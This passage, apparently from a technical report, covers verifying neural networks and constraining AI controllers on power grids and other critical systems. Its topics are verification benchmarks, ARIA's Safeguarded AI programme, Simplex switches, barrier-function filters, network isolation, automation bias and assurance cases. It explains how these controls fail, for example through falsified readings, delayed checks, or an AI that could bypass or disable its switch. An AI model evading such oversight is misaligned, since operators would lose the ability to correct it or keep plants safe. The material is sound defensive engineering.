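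The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, a benchmark with very small networks. Without it, the share solved falls to 91 per cent. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks.

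| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Sort questions to chatbots, including medical ones | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ml4acopf | Choose settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
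| Traffic signs | Recognise road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ViT | Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu verification problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The ViT networks are less than a thousandth of its size, and each pixel could change by only one step of brightness out of 255, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. These networks are transformers, like large language models, and their designers had already shrunk them to make verification easier. A language model has billions of parameters or more, so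 a comparable proof about the control-room assistant is unlikely soon.

Expertise also affects the results. Many teams tune their tools to the benchmarks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, solved only 46 per cent of the main track. Its developer intended it partly to indicate what people without specialist knowledge could achieve. A utility verifying its own neural network for the first time may get results closer to 46 per cent than to 94 per cent.

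### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. The published counts don't separate false proofs from unsupported claims of a violation, although a false proof is much more dangerous to someone relying on the result.

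False proofs are also harder to find than false counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually don't know in advance whether a property holds. If one tool reports a proof, they count it as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That may be a real advance or an undetected bug. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack program easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

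Two benchmarks address this problem directly. One converts logic puzzles with known answers into neural networks. The other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN's only recorded error occurred on that benchmark.

A correct proof usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers round, and they may round differently depending on the hardware and the order of the sums, so an output proved to be just below a limit could actually be just above it. The competition handles this by checking counterexamples on one fixed software version, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can't settle borderline cases for every machine. An engineer can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs, such as 1.49 instead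 of 1.5.

Checking a verifier's results is more urgent when an AI system helped to write it. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved problems and no recorded errors, by having Anthropic's Claude write the code over two months. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller than the verifier.

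### Proofs about networks for power grids

Grid operators want the grid to be N-1 secure, meaning that it would stay within its limits after losing any one line or other component. Checking this by conventional calculation takes time, especially for thousands of combinations of demand, wind and generation. A trained neural network can classify each combination as safe or unsafe almost instantly.

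In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) developed a method to prove how such classifiers behave. They applied it to test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. For the 14-bus grid, a "safe" state also had to be one in which small disturbances die out.

The 9-bus grid had three generators, a wind farm producing up to 300 megawatts, and a load that could vary from 0 to 200 megawatts. The classifier took four of these quantities as inputs and had 150 ReLUs. It correctly classified 98.3 per cent of 1,500 test points. Of its 26 errors, 11 were the dangerous kind, where it classified an unsafe state as safe.

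Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis encoded the network as a mixed-integer problem. They used it to prove that no change smaller than a given size could alter the classification of a particular point, and to calculate the largest box around a point within which the classification stays the same. For example, the classification might be "safe" whenever one generator produces 50 to 100 megawatts and another 30 to 80. Finding a box took 5.5 seconds on average on a laptop. Setting 80 per cent of the weights to zero and retraining the network reduced this to 0.3 seconds but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

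The method can prove that the network gives the same answer throughout a region, but that answer may be wrong, for example if the network wrongly classifies the whole region as safe. The researchers therefore checked the boxes against the grid's equations by calculating how far an unsafe state was from the nearest state that was really safe. They also added the misclassified points to the training data, which made the 9-bus classifier more accurate and more resistant to adversarial inputs.

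Optimal power flow is the problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost while keeping every generator and line within its limits. In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that approximate the solution by choosing generator settings. They proved worst-case bounds on how far a prediction could violate a limit, how far it could be from the best settings, and how much extra it could cost.

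The proven worst cases were up to ten times as large as those conventional methods had found by trying examples. To illustrate, tests might suggest that the network overloads a line by at most 2 per cent when it could overload it by 20 per cent. The worst cases occurred at the edges of the range of inputs used in training, and training the network on a wider range than it would meet in use reduced them.

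Both projects relied largely on simplified equations. The equations for an alternating-current (AC) grid multiply voltages together, which makes an exact answer much harder to calculate. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) quotes an earlier team that couldn't find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. The paper's relaxation gives significantly tighter bounds than a leading commercial solver, but bounds are still weaker than an exact answer.

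More recent work has largely accepted this trade-off. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes exact mixed-integer proofs as poorly scalable and uses the same family of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN. It applies these bounds during training to keep the network's worst violations small, rather than only measuring them afterwards.

The ml4acopf benchmark shows how far the newest tools can go. In each problem, the tool must determine whether a neural network's settings could violate one of four kinds of constraint by more than a tolerance: the balance of power at each bus, the limits on lines, the limits on generators, and the limits on voltage. The designers made this check possible by adding the AC equations to the neural network as extra layers. The largest neural network has 402 inputs, two for each of the grid's 201 loads. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems, which had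 an average time limit of ten minutes.

This result shows that verifiers can now handle the AC equations for a medium-sized test grid, at least near one operating point. It doesn't show that the problem the solver couldn't solve on the 39-bus grid is now easy. The benchmark varies demand only around one chosen pattern, whereas an operator needs to know the worst violation over all the demand the grid might meet. The benchmark's designers also concede that their variations don't exactly match physical laws. They chose the size of the variations and the tolerance so that a simple search wouldn't find a violation, which means that 62 proofs out of 69 isn't an estimate of how often such networks are safe.

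### From the network to the world around it

All these proofs concern a network's outputs, but an operator cares about what happens to the grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that aim to connect the two. Each gives an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee using three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

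Suppose an AI system decides how much power a large battery should release. A nearby line can carry 100 megawatts and is carrying 80. The world model includes the assumptions that other changes on the grid will add at most 8 megawatts to the line and that half of whatever the battery releases will flow through it. The specification is that the line never carries more than 100 megawatts. If the AI system proposes to release 20 megawatts, the load on the line would be at most 80 + 8 + 10 = 98, so the verifier approves. If it proposes 30, the load could reach 103, so the verifier refuses. The largest release it would approve is 24 megawatts.

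The verifier doesn't have to examine how the AI system arrived at 20, so the system could be far too large for the methods used in VNN-COMP. But each approval covers only one proposed action, so the check has to be run every time. A guarantee covering all future actions would need a proof about the neural network and the grid together.

### Safeguarded AI and the electricity grid

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director, and his successor, Ammann, wrote a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. According to that plan, the programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifiable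 "gatekeepers".

Electricity was a leading example. According to Dalrymple, Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, partly because operators can't tell how close they are to a blackout and so leave a wide margin. He proposed that engineers, with help from AI, translate requirements such as a minimum voltage or a minimum duration of backup power into equations. An advanced AI system would then produce a specialised controller and a proof that the controller met those requirements. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. In June 2025 the research teams were still developing the mathematical languages to describe such systems, and Dalrymple wrote that significant work remained before any use in critical infrastructure.

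In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled the programme's plans to fund a team to develop the necessary machine-learning capabilities because it expected many of them to arrive soon without its help. It redirected the £18 million set aside for the team to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also concluded that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the near future, and shifted its attention to making society more resilient.

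Under Ammann's plan, AI systems would first be applied in cybersecurity, writing proofs about ordinary software. Researchers have previously written such proofs by hand. In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, software with proven components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. But proofs about larger programs have required far more labour, which AI might reduce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, to test this on software and hardware in commercial use.

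The programme will turn to energy, telecommunications and medical devices later, as the tools mature, and it ends in 2027. Grid operators therefore have a research agenda to follow, but no verified AI controller to install yet.

Ammann also warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. She suggests looking for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number, rather like its energy. If the number always falls until the system reaches its normal state, the system must settle there. An AI system can use any method to search for such a function, because a simple checker only has to confirm that the number always falls.

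VNN-COMP has a small benchmark of this kind, on the stability of a drone controller. Two tools solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, the benchmark models the drone as a small neural network trained to imitate the motion of a simplified drone in two dimensions, so the proofs establish stability only for that model.

### The specification gap

The strongest objection to formal verification is that a proof is only as reliable as its specification and its model of the world. In the battery example, suppose a second line is out of service and 70 per cent of the battery's power now flows through the first. The verifier still approves a release of 20 megawatts, and every step of its proof is correct, but the flow on the first line could reach 80 + 8 + 14 = 102 megawatts and overload it.

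In arguing against testing, Dalrymple points out that tests may leave out an event such as several substations failing together during a cyberattack. But a proof leaves it out too if nobody put it into the world model. The 9-bus classifier was trained to recognise whether the grid could survive the loss of any one of six lines, so a proof about it would not show whether the grid could survive losing two. False data creates a similar gap. If an intruder changes the reading of the line's flow from 95 megawatts to 80, the verifier will correctly analyse a grid state that differs from the real one.

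The specification can be wrong even when the model is right. The Mars Polar Lander's software obeyed its requirements when it cut the engines too early. Recognising strokes has no complete specification, so for tasks like this engineers prove an easier property, such as that slight changes to a scan won't alter the software's answer. This doesn't show that the software can recognise strokes, because a program that answers "no stroke" to every scan also has this property.

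The safeNLP benchmark has a subtler version of this problem. It tests whether a classifier recognises risky questions however people phrase them. Each question and its rewordings are converted into points in a 30-dimensional space, with a box drawn around them, and the verifier checks every point in the box. It found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof also doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

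Supporters of formal verification accept that errors can remain in the specification and the assumptions. Ammann treats this as an advantage, because people then know where to look for them. Engineers can't review millions of weights, but they can review two assumptions about a line and ask what happens when its neighbour is out of service. Her programme is funding tools that help them by suggesting unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

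Supporters also argue that the model doesn't have to be complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, it needs only the detail relevant to the specification, and it should be conservative where possible. The engineers could assume that between 50 and 70 per cent of the battery's power flows through the line. The guarantee would then hold with or without the second line, but the largest release the verifier could approve would fall from 24 megawatts to 17. Each such precaution makes the battery less useful, and if the engineers allow for every possibility, the verifier may not be able to approve any release.

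This defence is most convincing where the requirements already exist as numbers. Power engineers have long agreed on limits for lines, generators and voltages, and their equations for how electricity flows have been tested. Mobile networks have some comparable limits, such as a minimum signal strength. In medicine, a cap on an insulin dose is easy to specify, but "the right diagnosis" isn't. Even for a grid, somebody has to decide which combinations of failures the model should include, and a hazard analysis is better than a verifier for finding them.

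Dalrymple and Ammann both rely on monitoring during operation to handle assumptions that turn out to be false. In the battery example, a monitor could compare the measured flow on the line with the flow the model predicts, and raise an alarm when they diverge. By then the AI system's guarantee no longer holds, and the operator needs another controller that can take over before the line overheats.

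## Limiting what the AI component can do

The controller that takes over has an easier job than the AI system because it must keep the line within its limit but doesn't have to find the most profitable moment to release the battery's power. Control engineers use this difference in a method called runtime assurance. They leave the complicated component unverified and surround it with a few checks and simple controls that people can read, test and often prove correct.

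*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the learned controller's authority, because complete verification of realistic systems remains out of reach. This method also suits grid companies because it does not require them to know a device's algorithm. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that manufacturers may refuse to disclose how their batteries and inverters make decisions, and that a distribution company would have thousands of such devices to analyse.

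### Two controllers and a switch

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the best-known design, Simplex, in the 1990s. An advanced controller normally runs the plant. A simpler, trusted controller, which usually performs less well, can replace it. Decision logic checks the plant at fixed intervals and switches to the trusted controller if the advanced one is about to make the plant unsafe.

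The timing of the switch matters most, because the trusted controller needs time to act before the system exceeds a safe limit. Suppose a battery feeds a line that can carry 100 megawatts. The AI system can raise the flow by at most 2 megawatts per second, and the trusted controller needs three seconds to stop a rise. The flow could grow by 6 megawatts in that time, so the trusted controller has to take over at 94 megawatts or below. If it waited until 95 megawatts, the flow could reach 101 before the rise stopped.

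A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can take over there and keep the plant within its limits from then on. Here the highest recoverable flow is 94 megawatts. If the decision logic checks the flow once a second, it has to switch to the trusted controller as soon as the flow exceeds 92 megawatts, because the flow could rise from 93 at one check to 95 at the next.

| Part | What engineers must show |
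|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Nothing about its decisions, only that it can't bypass or disable the switch |
| Trusted controller | From every recoverable state, it keeps the plant within its limits |
| Decision logic | It always switches while the state is still recoverable, and it completes every check on time |

The proofs also require a model of the plant, which in this example provides the figures of 2 megawatts per second and three seconds. The rule for handing control back to the AI system needs no proof, because the decision logic keeps checking afterwards. Engineers design this rule mainly to stop the two controllers from alternating every few moments.

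Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested the design on a detailed simulation of a small grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The advanced controller was a neural network that regulated the voltage from the solar panels. The trusted controller was a droop controller, a simple kind of rule that power engineers have long used. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts, and the decision logic checked it every 3.2 milliseconds.

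To test the switch, the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch operated at an average of 492.1 volts, about three checks, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have passed the limit of 494.4 volts. A switch that operated much earlier would have been just as safe but would have interrupted a good controller more often.

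With only the solar panels connected, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller, and it never triggered the switch in those comparisons. When the researchers manipulated its inputs to provoke dangerous commands, the droop controller took over in time. But each run lasted only ten seconds, and the battery never changed between charging and discharging. The proof also relied on a simplified grid model, whose voltages differed from those of the detailed simulation by up to 0.21 per cent.

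Engineers disagree about how much to prove about the trusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies it heavily, so that an advanced controller that could never pass certification can still be used, and another that assumes nothing about it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second view. Their design checks the trusted controller's commands during operation as well, so even that controller can be a neural network. They prove the design safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions among F-16 aircraft although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The safety proof then depends entirely on the checks, which need a good prediction of what each command will do.

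Switching controllers suddenly can itself disturb a plant. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies this as one of the two main difficulties with Simplex, the other being how to set the switch without sacrificing safety or performance. It proposes blending the two controllers' commands, using weights that change during operation.

### Trimming an action

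Unlike a switch, a safety filter leaves the AI system in control and changes a command only as much as safety requires. To build one, engineers define a safe set of plant states. Every state in the set must be within the limits, and from each one, some available action must keep the plant inside the set, whatever disturbance comes next.

They describe the set with a function h, which is positive inside it, zero at its edge and negative outside. The function is a control barrier function if, from every state in the set, some action satisfies this condition:

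h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

The number γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that the plant may use up in one step. If h starts positive and every step obeys the condition, h never becomes negative.

Suppose an AI system adjusts the voltage at a substation. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, and here the limit is 1.05, or 5 per cent above normal. The margin is h = 1.05 − voltage. The voltage is now 1.03, so h is 0.02. Other events on the grid could raise the voltage by up to 0.01 before the next check. The AI system requests an increase of 0.03, which together with those events could take the voltage to 1.07.

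With γ = 1, the filter only requires h(next) to be at least 0. The margin of 0.02 has to cover both the AI system's step and the worst disturbance, so the filter cuts the step from 0.03 to 0.01. With γ = 0.5, the plant may use only 0.01, half of its margin. The worst disturbance could use all of that, so the filter allows no increase.

In general, the largest permitted step is γ × h(now) − 0.01. When this number is negative, the filter orders a reduction.

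| γ | Largest step at 1.03 | Highest voltage before the filter orders a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | −0.005 | 1.01 |

A smaller γ slows the approach to the limit and leaves room for errors in the measurements or the model. It also makes the AI system less useful. At γ = 0.25 the system can't hold the voltage at 1.03, even though 1.03 is well within the rules and may be the best setting for the grid.

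No choice of γ can make up for equipment that is too weak. At the limit of 1.05 the margin is zero, so the filter has to command a reduction of 0.01 to cancel the worst disturbance. If the equipment can lower the voltage by only 0.005 per step, a run of bad disturbances will push the voltage over the limit. The engineers then need stronger equipment or a good reason to assume smaller disturbances.

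In a larger grid, designers also have to decide where the calculation runs. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, designed filters to keep a grid's frequency within limits after a sudden loss of generation or demand. Their ideal filter does this in the model, but it needs a central computer with a model of the grid. They considered that impractical, so they derived a version that each inverter can run on its own, using only local estimates of the frequency and how fast it is changing. The local filters can let the frequency go past its limit by an amount that the researchers can estimate. That amount depends on how quickly the filters respond, how the load varies and how wrong the local estimates are.

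### What the limits cost in practice

Developers can also discourage violations during training by deducting points for them. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) explains that such penalties give no guarantee about any particular decision. A controller may still break a limit if it gains more points elsewhere than it loses, or if it never learned to expect a penalty in that situation. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), two controllers trained with penalties had many voltage violations at first and fewer after about 500 training runs, but one continued to have occasional small violations. A third controller, with a layer that corrected unsafe commands, had no violations at any point in training.

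*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that limits a learned heating controller's energy use. The study simulated a month of heating in one bedroom of a Swiss flat. The grid operator could ask the flat to use up to 30 per cent more or less energy than usual for a few hours. Without the filter, the controller missed some requests, although its training had penalised this. The filter divides the energy left in the budget by the time left, and the controller may exceed this average only by a tolerance that shrinks towards the end of the period. With the filter, the flat met every request.

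| Controller | Cost (Swiss francs) | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, ignoring the grid's requests | 40.75 | 134.62 | 97.12 |
| Learned, without the filter | 18.07 | 63.68 | 100.56 |
| Learned, with the filter | 19.42 | 69.02 | 103.56 |

One degree-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfortable range. The filter achieved full compliance with small increases in cost (7 per cent) and discomfort (3 per cent). The paper's abstract reports lower cost and energy use with the filter than with the learned controller alone, but the monthly figures show the opposite when both versions were serving the grid. The filter protected only the grid operator's limit, as the tenant's comfort wasn't part of the safe set.

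A filter may rarely have to act if the controller has learned to respect the limit during training. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, corrected a controller's unsafe commands during training and then tested it without corrections. Software played the role of the human. On a small simulated grid with voltage limits of 0.95 and 1.05, a controller trained in the ordinary way violated the limits in 0.49 per cent of the voltages checked. The corrected controller had no violations in 1,200 time intervals and also wasted the least power. But its largest deviation was 0.0489, close to the limit of 0.05. Even if the intervals were independent, 1,200 without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of one in 400. This controller would therefore still need a filter, although the filter would rarely intervene.

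These experiments were simulations. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) cites a trial in a real campus building, where a controller held temperature violations to an average of 5 per cent and used 20.5 per cent less energy than the usual controller. Building managers can decide how much discomfort to accept in exchange for savings. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), one simulated controller saved 27.6 per cent of the energy but left the building outside the comfortable range 37.8 per cent of the time, while another saved 2.4 per cent and left it outside that range 15.4 per cent of the time. Grid operators cannot accept an overheating line in exchange for savings, so results from buildings are weak evidence of what they would lose by using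 a filter.

### Limits built into the network and the plant

If a software filter runs on the same computer as the AI system, one fault or intruder can disable both. Engineers therefore also use wiring, account permissions and separate equipment to limit what the AI component can reach.

The strictest network limit is a one-way data flow, which a device called a data diode can enforce physically. If a utility puts a diode between its plant and an outside forecasting model, the model receives measurements but can't send anything back. The model therefore can't control the plant directly, and a person has to read its forecast on another screen and decide what to do. Many programs wait for a reply before they send more data, and Australia's cyber security agency warns that a wrongly deployed diode can block these replies and harm the plant's operation (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

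Restricted permissions, such as the control-room assistant's read-only access to tickets, apply the same idea to accounts. A battery's owner can set a maximum output in the battery's electronics, which the AI system cannot access. A fixed maximum has to suit the worst conditions, so in the earlier example the owner would have to set it at 17 megawatts all year, although 24 is safe whenever the second line is in service. A filter can adjust the limit as conditions change, but it needs reliable data.

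Independent protection equipment, such as a power line's protection relay, backs up these limits. It should have its own sensor and power supply and accept no commands from the AI system. It is a crude last resort, because disconnecting a line shifts its power onto other lines. Attackers also target this equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) lists Triton, malicious software that in 2017 attacked the systems protecting human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant. If the AI system and the relay share a network, an intruder may be able to reach both.

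Human approval suits decisions that can wait. An operator can review a plan to switch a line out of service tomorrow, but nobody can review each command from a voltage controller that issues over 300 a second. With fast controllers, people can only approve limits in advance and keep the ability to switch the AI system off. They also need to be able to run the plant by hand, or with older controls, for as long as the AI system is unavailable.

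### Weeks to months without the cloud

On 5 May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for a conflict in which the internet, telecommunications and vendors are unavailable or untrustworthy, and intruders are already inside the control network. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense writes in the trade magazine POWER that operators should plan for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated", and prepare to replace equipment or work manually if isolation fails. The trade body for American hospitals, AHA (2026), passed CISA's advice on to its members on 6 May.

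Australia had set a target of three months in October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate warned then that automated processes which cross from an isolated network to its neighbours will mostly have to be done by hand. Joint guidance with CISA and other agencies followed in July 2026. It tells operators to map every connection to their vital systems, including links to cloud services and "private cloud" products, and gives an example of how a transmission company might disconnect in five stages:

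1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control network.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between the control network and other networks.
4. Cut lower-priority links to other companies' control networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The guidance is about networks in general, but it also affects AI. The utility would deliberately disconnect a cloud-based model by the third stage at the latest, perhaps in a week when demand is high and staff are stretched. An operator who uses such a model for control therefore needs a trusted controller that can run the plant for three months. A Simplex proof would show that this controller is safe for that long, but not that it can run the plant cheaply enough or that the company still employs the people to supervise it.

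A model moved to the utility's own servers may still need weather forecasts from outside or a vendor's server to confirm its licence. POWER reports that CISA wants operators to plan for dependence on licensing servers. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, written for water utilities, highlights services that control networks often take from the office network, such as user directories, clocks and backups. A local model that depends on any of these may stop working when the network is isolated. The joint guidance advises operators to test isolation of all vital systems together periodically, because testing one at a time may not reveal every dependency. According to the news site Cybersecurity Dive, CISA also wants equipment vendors to remove barriers to isolation.

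Isolated systems miss security updates, and staff carry files into them on portable drives that may be infected. Mobile networks and other services that depend on outside connections may be unable to isolate fully, and the joint guidance advises them to strengthen the boundary instead. Isolation also does little against an intruder who is already inside. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, says that isolation is not enough if operators have no control within their own networks. Giving an AI component narrow permissions also helps here, because an intruder who takes it over gains only those permissions.

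### Wrong readings, late checks and missing fallbacks

Every switch and filter depends on measurements. In the voltage example, suppose the sensor shows 1.03 when the true voltage is 1.04. With γ = 1, the filter allows a step of 0.01, and the worst disturbance raises the voltage to 1.06. With γ = 0.5, it allows no step, and the voltage reaches 1.05 at most. The smaller γ happens to be enough for an error of 0.01, but not for an error of 0.02. An intruder who can falsify the reading can make the error as large as they need, so the filter needs a second sensor on a different network path and a rule for handling disagreements between the two.

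The worst disturbance must also include the actions of other controllers. If two AI systems adjust the same voltage and each is allowed to raise it by 0.01, together they could raise it to 1.06. Similarly, two radio applications that are both working correctly can together leave a caller without a signal.

A correct check can come too late to prevent a violation. In the microgrid experiment, the neural network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds. This was longer than the 3.2 milliseconds between checks, so every command arrived one step late. There were only about three steps between the switch and a violation, so if the decision logic had also been remote, a few more steps of delay could have used up the whole margin. Damare and colleagues kept the decision logic inside the simulated grid. An operator who rents an AI controller from a cloud company should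 likewise keep the decision logic and the trusted controller on site.

The design also fails if there is nothing safe to fall back on. On a power grid, doing nothing is a poor fallback when a line is already overloaded or about to be. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) simulated a small grid that had just lost a line. A "shield" predicted the effect of each command one step ahead and took no action if the command would overload a line. Without the shield, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps out of 200, and the most heavily used line reached 121 per cent of its limit. With the shield, the grid ran for 158 steps, but the peak was still 114 per cent.

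A different controller, which chose from a small set of switching plans, survived all 200 steps behind the same shield with a peak of 85 per cent. On a larger grid, the ordinary controller survived every run without a shield, so the shield had no failures to prevent. Malik's paper is a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes, so its exact figures are weak evidence. It does illustrate a problem that better prediction wouldn't solve, which is that on a badly stressed grid, the only action that protects the lines may be to disconnect customers, who may include a hospital.

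In intensive care, even defining a recoverable state is difficult. Suppose an AI system adjusts the flow of a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure. If the filter rejects a command, it could keep the drug at its last rate, but this may be wrong within minutes if the patient starts to bleed. Stopping the drug could be worse. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on how fast a power line heats up, but nobody can give a reliable worst case for how a very sick patient will respond. A hospital can limit the dose and how quickly it changes, and call a nurse when the system reaches either limit. The nurse is then the fallback, so the hospital has to show that one can reach the bed in time even on the busiest night of the year.

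### When approval becomes a habit

People who check an automated system tend to accept its output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified only 20 per cent correctly, and the most experienced group 46 per cent.

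These percentages can't be applied directly to a control room, where the task and training are different. But the conditions that encourage the habit are similar, and they get worse as the AI system improves. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and an operator reviews 20 per shift. The operator will see a dangerous one about once every 50 shifts. If an alert operator catches nine out of ten dangerous proposals, one will get through for every 10,000 proposals reviewed. If habit reduces the catch rate to 46 per cent, the experienced radiologists' rate, one will get through for about every 1,850.

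An approval step can also make a plant less safe if its owner treats it as a reason to remove another safeguard. A company might widen the AI system's permissions because a person approves every action, while that person approves the actions because the system has a filter. Both are then relying on a safeguard that is weaker than they assume.

Owners can make approval more meaningful by reserving it for the few actions with severe consequences, and by asking operators to record their own decision before they see the AI system's. They can also insert wrong proposals that the plant will never carry out, as airports insert images of weapons to test luggage screeners. The share that operators catch gives regulators better evidence of how well approval works than a log of signatures does.

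## Arguing that the system is safe: assurance cases

The share of planted errors that operators catch is evidence about one safeguard. Before a utility's board lets an AI system control a large battery, the board may also receive a hazard analysis, a threat model, a proof about the switch to the trusted controller and test results, each from a different team. The battery can still be dangerous even if all of these are correct. For example, the proof may assume a sensor accuracy that nobody measured, because each team thought another had measured it.

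An assurance case is a written argument that explains how the pieces of evidence about a system fit together, so that others can attack the reasoning. Engineers who favour assurance cases conclude that this argument is needed because no technique is enough on its own. If the argument concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

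*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives two reasons to use safety cases for the most capable AI models. Writing out the argument exposes gaps in a risk assessment, and developers can choose the methods that suit their system instead of following a fixed list of tests.

### A small case for a battery

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims, called goals, go in rectangles. Strategies, which explain how smaller goals support a larger one, go in parallelograms. Pieces of evidence, called solutions, go in circles. Other shapes hold the context in which a goal applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a strategy. A diamond under a goal means that the argument for it is unfinished.

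The following assurance case is for the battery whose AI system hands control to a trusted controller when the flow on a line exceeds 92 megawatts.

| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The battery never overloads the line |
| C1 | Context | The line can carry 100 megawatts; the case covers this site and this version of the control software |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue that the trusted controller can stop a rise in time and always gets the chance to |
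| J1 | Justification | The hazard analysis found no other way for the battery to overload the line |
| A1 | Assumption | The flow rises by at most 2 megawatts per second |
| G2 | Goal | The trusted controller stops any rise within three seconds |
| Sn1 | Solution for G2 | A proof about the controller and tests on the installed battery |
| G3 | Goal | The switch operates before the flow passes 94 megawatts |
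| Sn2 | Solution for G3 | A proof for one check per second, and records of how long the checks take |
| G4 | Goal | The AI system can't bypass or disable the switch |
| Sn3 | Solution for G4 | The threat model and an attempted break-in by hired testers |

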